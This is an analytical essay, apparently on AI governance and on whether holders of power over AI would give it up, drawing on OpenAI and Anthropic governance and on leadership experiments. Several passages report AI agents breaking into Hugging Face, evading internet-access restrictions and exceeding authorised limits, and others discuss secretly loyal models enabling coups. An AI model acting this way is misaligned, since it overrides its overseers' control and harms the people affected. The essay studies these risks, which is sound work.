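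Quartz reports that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless the directors resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for changes to OpenAI's governance. Within days the two sides agreed on Altman's return. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) reports that he formally resumed the job on 29 November with a new three-member board.

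Altman could fairly say his statement had been accurate. "The board did that," he said at Davos two months later, according to Fortune (2024). The philosopher Toby Ord concluded the opposite in Guest and Meaker's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023), saying that the board turned out to be unable to fire Altman "and that was bad".

The directors could take away Altman's title, but employees and Microsoft controlled the labour and computing that OpenAI needed, and they wanted him back. His position resembled that of a president whose army will not accept his removal. But the episode is poor evidence that Altman clung to power, because the employees had their own reasons to act, including the risk that their shares would lose much of their value and a belief that the board had behaved badly.

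### A promise changed in stages

OpenAI says it restructured because it needed billions of dollars that donors would not provide. At the end of 2024 it proposed removing the nonprofit's control of the business, but it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors, so legal pressure preserved the original promise at least in form.

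Musk's lawsuit, filed in 2024, sought up to $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring. In 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in California took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk had three years to sue OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Business Today's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit, says court never ruled on core allegations* explains.

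Gradual change makes this kind of promise hard to enforce. Musk argued that he didn't understand the extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, and OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier. Someone who sues after the first small step may have little harm to show, but may miss the filing deadline by waiting for clear proof.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, arranged in advance to give outsiders some control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, and Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the arrangements are designed to insulate them from financial interest in the company. A special share lets the trust elect and remove directors, and this power grew as time passed and Anthropic raised money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who advised the company, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*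 that the trust would eventually elect most of the board. Anthropic says that directors appointed by the trust are now in the majority, so the promised transfer of power took place.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objects that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. How much that matters depends on who has the votes, and Anthropic reorganised those when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the planned division of control:

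| Who votes | What they control |
|---|---|
| The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of those votes |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |

Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can replace directors, who presumably could dismiss him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them have left.

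The filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). That may be true, since shareholders who wanted faster profits could otherwise push the company to take more risks. But the founders' votes would also protect them from shareholders who thought them reckless. Under the plan, the founders' special share would disappear after most of them leave, but the plan sets no date by which they must leave.

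### The pledge to pause

In its earlier safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

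This is a mild form of existential-stakes reasoning, because it justifies continuing on the grounds that leaving the work to others would be more dangerous. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to stop has little value if the company can withdraw it whenever stopping would let a rival get ahead.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as confirming that the company will not slow down alone. Evaluators with good access could expose a broken promise much sooner than a lawsuit could, but access to a company's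 models does not by itself give them authority to stop its work.

Financial commitments also make pausing harder. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. The company would therefore owe more than $40 billion a year even if it paused its most valuable work. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

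### Costly restraint at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

After an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its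 authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions delayed products in a highly competitive market, so they are better evidence of willingness to accept a loss than a statement of principle. They also show that a company can stop when its rivals have not. But OpenAI kept its models and decided for itself when it would be safe to continue, so it restrained its use of power without giving any up. The July break-in was also public by then, and another could have brought lawsuits or new regulation, so self-interest may explain the pauses just as well as conscience does.

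### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. An article in Common Dreams dismisses it as self-regulation. That criticism is fair about enforcement, but an auditor's findings could still make violations harder to hide.

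Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will recommend within 120 days what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) explains that it will also suggest better ways to respond to incidents under existing legal authority. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton said the risk of not being first was high. That concern could later become a reason to take control of the leading laboratories or to delay giving it back.

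### Competition, law and the love of power

None of these cases involved emergency control of AI. Each company faced rivals, investors and courts, and its leaders could not stop anyone else from building a similar system. Competition explains well enough why Anthropic dropped its pledge, even if its leaders' feelings about power did not change. OpenAI's need for capital also explains much of its restructuring, and pressure from two attorneys general explains why the nonprofit kept formal control.

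Someone with emergency control of AI could no longer use competition as an excuse for breaking a promise. If competition is the main reason AI companies break promises, that person should find it easier to keep one. If the main reason is attachment to control, they would be more likely to break it, because they would also face much less outside pressure to keep it. The companies' conduct so far cannot show which explanation is right, because all of them have had competitors.

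Musk's demands in 2017 are the best evidence in this record that someone wanted control for its own sake. But he was expected to provide much of the money, so he may instead have wanted a say in how OpenAI spent it.

### Calls for the government to take over

In autumn 2026 some writers and politicians wanted the government to do much more than supervise AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that oligarchs should not control what he called a weapon of mass destruction. After readers took this as a call to rescue the companies' owners, he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. After the November elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress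 saves us from AI disaster* suggested that large majorities in both houses might support "kill switches" for AI systems.

Bans, kill switches and nationalisation would give a government different kinds of power over AI. A ban or a kill switch would let it stop AI systems, but wouldn't necessarily give it any to use. Nationalisation would give it the systems, usually with no promise to return them. None of the three is a plan for emergency control, which is exclusive and temporary.

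The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control of AI and argues that every major technological revolution has prompted demands for such control. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* accepts that a rare AI disaster might justify emergency action but warns that existing emergency laws are too broad. Many American states wrote theirs for floods, fires and enemy attacks. After declaring an emergency, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property, and might therefore be able to use one of these laws to seize a data centre.

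The same article describes how states limited such powers only after governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes depended on courts, voters and officials that the governor did not control.

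### When a ruler no longer needs people

The soldiers, officials and staff a ruler depends on can refuse orders, work slowly or warn others. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could do the work of these people, letting a small group seize or keep power without their cooperation.

The fewer people an illegal order needs, the more likely it is to stay secret. Suppose it needs the help of 100 people, each of whom has a 2% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. If AI systems do most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to about 90%. But real people influence each other, so one refusal may encourage many more, or fear may silence everyone.

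Copies of the same AI model are much less independent of one another than human officials are. If the developer has trained a model to refuse illegal orders, every copy may refuse, which would be a stronger check than a few brave officials. But if the model has been trained to obey one person, there may be no refusals. Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, in which a model seems to serve its users but covertly works for someone else. A leader could fake a handover by giving parliament AI systems that secretly still serve the leader.

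OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests how AI might change a struggle over control. After the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, he returned largely because employees threatened to resign and the company could not function without them. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. If that succeeds, a threat to resign will have less force at any company that does it, and control will depend more on whom the AI systems obey. The board could dismiss a popular chief executive without fearing a walkout if the systems obeyed it, but a vote to dismiss him might have no effect if they obeyed him.

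*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a small group in this position. In one of its two endings, the United States slows down to make its AI safer and concentrates computing power in the leading company. A committee of company leaders and government officials oversees the systems, which become far more capable than people. Humanity goes on to settle the solar system, but this happy ending is invented and cannot show how a real committee would behave. By the end, the public can do little to force the committee to share its power and must rely largely on its members' goodwill and their ability to restrain each other.

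## What makes a hand-over more likely

When nobody can force a holder of power to leave, a hand-over depends on what the holder wants and expects. Others may be able to influence this by choosing the holder differently, asking for explanations, defining the job as a duty, or making life after the job safer. Most experiments on these measures test how selfishly people divide money, so they provide only indirect evidence about hand-overs.

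### Choosing leaders by lot

Someone who wins a post in open competition may conclude that they are exceptional and deserve more than other people. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested whether using chance in the selection prevents this. They put 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave everyone a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the 144 groups, the best scorer became leader. In another third, the leader was drawn by lot from all six members. In the rest, the leader was drawn by lot from the three best scorers. This last method copies a procedure that the University of Basel adopted in 1718 to stop powerful families from controlling the appointment of professors.

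Each leader then chose one of four ways to pay the group, much as in the Swiss pay experiments:

- 210 points for everyone
- 220 for the leader and 190 for each of the others
- 270 for the leader and 130 for each of the others
- 370 for the leader and 10 for each of the others

The last option left the group with 420 points in total, compared with 1,260 under the equal split. Before anyone knew who would lead, nearly all the groups had favoured one of the first two options.

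Berger and colleagues expected that chance would restrain overconfident leaders, those who overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The table shows how many leaders took 270 or 370 points. The counts for overconfident leaders come from the study, and the counts for other leaders follow from its statistical estimates.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
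|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |
| Lot among the best three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |

Overconfident leaders were much less selfish when they were picked from the shortlist by lot than when they had won outright (12% against 39%, p = 0.025). The other leaders were more selfish when picked by lot, and across all leaders the selection method made almost no difference. Berger and colleagues focus on the overconfident leaders because, by their definition, only overconfident people can show hubris. But followers who receive 10 points are equally well off whether or not their leader is overconfident, so the other leaders' results matter too.

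With groups this small, chance may explain part of both patterns. People who thought they had scored poorly may also have treated being drawn as a windfall. The overconfident winners were probably not just following a shared belief that better leaders deserve more. When Berger and colleagues told other students how the competition worked and how well its winners had scored, only 7% thought one of the selfish payments appropriate.

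The shortlist also produced less able leaders on average. Outright winners answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn from the shortlist answered about three and a half more. This loss of ability is smaller when the people on the shortlist are close in ability.

Drawing lots cannot restrain someone who has already seized control of AI. It could help if governments agreed in advance to choose the director of an emergency agency by lot, or filled later vacancies that way. A draw would also make it harder for one faction to install its own candidate, unless that faction wrote the shortlist. Any humbling effect would not depend on a court or army to enforce it, so it could in principle survive in someone who controls the most capable AI systems. But the students made their choice minutes after the draw, and a director who has run those systems for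 five uneventful years will have found other reasons to think herself exceptional.

### Having to explain a decision

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to others. People can answer for the outcome of a decision or for how they made it. A fund manager who answers only for her profits can gamble with her clients' savings and earn praise if she is lucky. If she has to explain how she chose the investment, she must show that the choice was reasonable given what she knew at the time.

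Diana Rus tested the effect of holding leaders accountable for how they make decisions in an experiment for her doctoral thesis, *The Dark Side of Leadership* (2009). Each of 82 business students believed they were leading three other people in an online team. Some leaders could use their evaluations to fire or reprimand subordinates, while others could only give feedback. Each leader then divided 420 points among the four team members, including themselves, and each point they kept gave them an entry in a lottery for €50 prizes. Before dividing the points, some leaders read instructions saying that the experimenter would interview them about how they had reached their decision and stressing that the experimenter had no interest in the amounts.

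Leaders who could fire people kept an average of 149 points if they did not expect to explain themselves in an interview and 121 if they did. Leaders who could only give feedback kept about 124 in either case. An equal share would have been 105, so even the powerful leaders who expected an interview favoured themselves slightly.

The 28-point difference is large, but each of the four groups had only about 20 people, and the 95% interval runs from 12 to 44. The students may also have become fairer because the interview led them to guess which answers the experimenter wanted, although none of them guessed the hypothesis when asked afterwards.

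Rus also surveyed 166 managers and supervisors in Britain. Among those with a strong sense of power, the ones who felt more accountable reported less self-serving behaviour, such as taking credit for subordinates' work. Among those with a weak sense of power, accountability made no clear difference. These were self-reports from a single questionnaire, so managers who felt more accountable may simply have admitted to less. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports the same pattern, but probably from the same data rather than an independent replication.

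Three 2013 studies by Pitesa and Thau, cited in *Perilous and Unaccountable* (Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan, 2024), provide better support. Participants made investment decisions with other people's money. Power made them more self-serving, but not when they had to justify how they made their decisions.

Some leaders will resist this kind of questioning. In 13 studies, Brady and colleagues found that dominant people, who gain influence through force and intimidation, were more willing to make decisions that benefited themselves and put most of the risk on others. They also preferred to be judged on outcomes. Such a person with emergency control of AI might invite the public to judge them by whether a catastrophe had happened, which would be an easy test to pass in any year with few threats.

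Questions about procedure would be harder to avoid. An inspector could ask what evidence the holder had examined before postponing a hand-over, who had argued for leaving, and what finding would have changed the decision. The inspector would not need to know the true risk of catastrophe to see whether the holder had consulted a critic. But a holder who has already decided to stay can still follow all the right steps, and may learn to write a convincing report.

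Formal rules may help even without an interview. In another of Rus's experiments, powerful leaders kept less for themselves when the organisation had set procedures for fair decisions. In a further experiment, powerful leaders who had been prompted to consider their subordinates' point of view kept a similarly low amount with or without the rules. This suggests that the rules work partly by reminding leaders of other people.

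All of these measures require somebody who can ask the questions and act on the answers. Tobore argues that people with little power can usually get redress only from a third party strong enough to punish or overrule the person above them. An employee with a complaint against the chief executive, for example, may have to go to court. Often no such third party exists, or it is biased or hard to reach. Each higher authority also hears fewer cases, and nobody can overturn the rulings of the highest one. People also tend to believe the powerful over their accusers. Tobore argues all this without citing studies that test whether accountability fails for these reasons.

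Someone with exclusive control of the most capable AI systems could be that highest authority in practice, whatever the law said. A court could demand an explanation and reject it, but the holder could ignore the ruling if AI systems had replaced the people who would otherwise enforce it. In Rus's experiment, the experimenter threatened no punishment, so merely expecting to explain themselves may restrain people. But the students were going to face the person running the session, over whom they had no power. A holder of AI control who appoints the inspectors would have power over them.

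### Power as a responsibility

Because people in power may escape outside checks, how they see their role matters a great deal. Brady and colleagues summarise a theory by Scholl and colleagues (2022) in which people can see power as an opportunity to pursue their goals or as a responsibility towards others. People who see it as an opportunity feel freer and focus more narrowly on their goals, while those who see it as a responsibility deliberate more and consider how their decisions will affect others.

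Power may also make leaders rely more on their own view of the role. In experiments and a survey, Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2010), in *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior*, found that powerful leaders followed their own beliefs about what good leaders do when they divided resources. Those who thought good leaders should enjoy the benefits of their position took more, while those who thought leaders should serve the group took less. Leaders with little power were more influenced by outside information, such as how well they had performed compared with their subordinates.

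If this holds for much greater power, it is worth shaping a future holder's idea of the job before they start, because outside information, including evidence that they are doing badly, may have less effect afterwards. The finding also fits research suggesting that power strengthens people's existing tendencies, though that idea comes mostly from priming experiments.

A sense of responsibility would probably make someone use power less selfishly, but it might not make them give it up. A considerate ruler can stay in power for decades, and someone who feels responsible for preventing extinction has a strong reason to stay.

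The effect may depend on what the holder feels responsible for. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance is responsible for the money and also for handing it over when the child reaches the agreed age. A trustee who keeps it because the heir seems careless has failed in that duty, however well the investments have done. An agency director could likewise see her job as keeping AI systems safe for parliament and preparing parliament to run them. Handing over control would then complete her work. If she instead saw herself as humanity's protector, leaving might feel like abandoning humanity.

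Researchers could compare these two descriptions by randomly assigning leaders either to protect a group's money or to hold it for a named successor, then giving them all an excuse to stay on. If the leaders with a named successor left more often, leaders' willingness to leave would depend on what their duty is as well as on feeling that they have one.

This measure needs no outside enforcement, so it could still work for someone with exclusive control of AI. But outsiders cannot see what the holder believes, and the holder's idea of the duty may change after years in charge. The director's actions would be better evidence than her statements. If she starts training her successors in the first year, for example, she makes herself easier to replace, and she would have little reason to do that if she planned to stay.

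### Making it safer to leave

A leader with a sincere sense of duty may still worry about what will happen after they leave. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* that this fear can make leaders self-serving, because they try to enjoy the benefits of power while they still can. They expect the effect to be stronger where people compete fiercely. If they are right, a secure future could make leaders behave better in office and make it easier for them to leave.

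Pensions, prizes, honours and immunity all reduce what a leader loses by going. The earlier rule for when a leader obstructs a fixed hand-over can include them. As before, V is the value of staying, c is the cost of obstruction, and p and q are the chances of a hand-over with and without the leader's cooperation. If the leader receives a reward worth R only after cooperating and leaving, obstruction pays when

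(p − q) × V > c + p × R

Suppose again that V is 100, c is 10, and obstruction would lower the chance of a hand-over from 90% to 60%. Without a reward, the leader can expect to gain 30 and lose 10 by obstructing, and so obstructs. A reward worth about 22 is enough to change that, even though staying in power is worth 100, because obstruction often fails and would then leave the leader with neither power nor the reward.

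Exclusive control of AI would make such rewards much less effective. If the leader could always obstruct a hand-over successfully and lose nothing by it, q and c would both be zero, and the reward would have to be worth as much to the leader as power itself. The leader might also control so much of the economy that a pension, or most other things people could offer, would add little to what they already had.

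The Ibrahim Prize, created by the telecoms businessman Mo Ibrahim, gives $5 million over ten years to former African heads of state or government who were elected, governed exceptionally well and left when their constitutional term ended. The list of winners cannot show whether the prize changes anyone's conduct, because leaders who meet these conditions may have left on time anyway. The first winner, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, stepped down in 2005, before Ibrahim announced the prize.

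A prize also offers recognition, which money cannot easily replace. Someone who controls AI and wants to be remembered for saving the world and then giving up power might value that recognition highly. But they would have to care what free people thought of them, since a ruler with enough control over information could arrange to be praised while staying in office.

Immunity reduces the fear of prosecution. It may have helped persuade General Djibo to hold elections in Niger, although he also needed foreign aid.

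Augusto Pinochet of Chile had legal protection and a post to hold after leaving the presidency. His government decreed an amnesty in 1978 that covered most crimes committed since his 1973 coup. After losing a referendum on his rule, he gave up the presidency in 1990 but remained commander of the army for eight more years, then became a senator for life. These protections may have made it easier for him to leave, although the other military commanders had also accepted the referendum result. British police arrested him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, and Chile's Supreme Court removed his immunity as a senator in 2000.

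Pinochet's case also shows why giving a leader another post after they step down can be dangerous. Commanding the army gave him power over the government that replaced his. A former director of an AI agency who stayed on as its chief engineer would be in a similar position. An honorary post would be safer because it would offer status without control of the systems.

The main objection to immunity is that it rewards abuse. Victims lose their chance of justice, and leaders who expect a pardon have less reason to obey the law. A government could reduce this problem by covering only acts that the holder committed in the first weeks of the emergency and disclosed, and by cancelling the protection if the holder missed the hand-over date. But such narrow immunity would not reassure someone who had committed serious crimes later, and that person might be the most determined to stay.

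Leaders must also trust whoever takes over to respect the agreement. Pinochet's arrest gave later rulers a reason to doubt such promises, and someone with exclusive control of AI could probably protect themselves better by staying in power than by relying on any law. Dividing the AI systems among several institutions at the hand-over might make the promise more believable, because no single successor could use them to take revenge.
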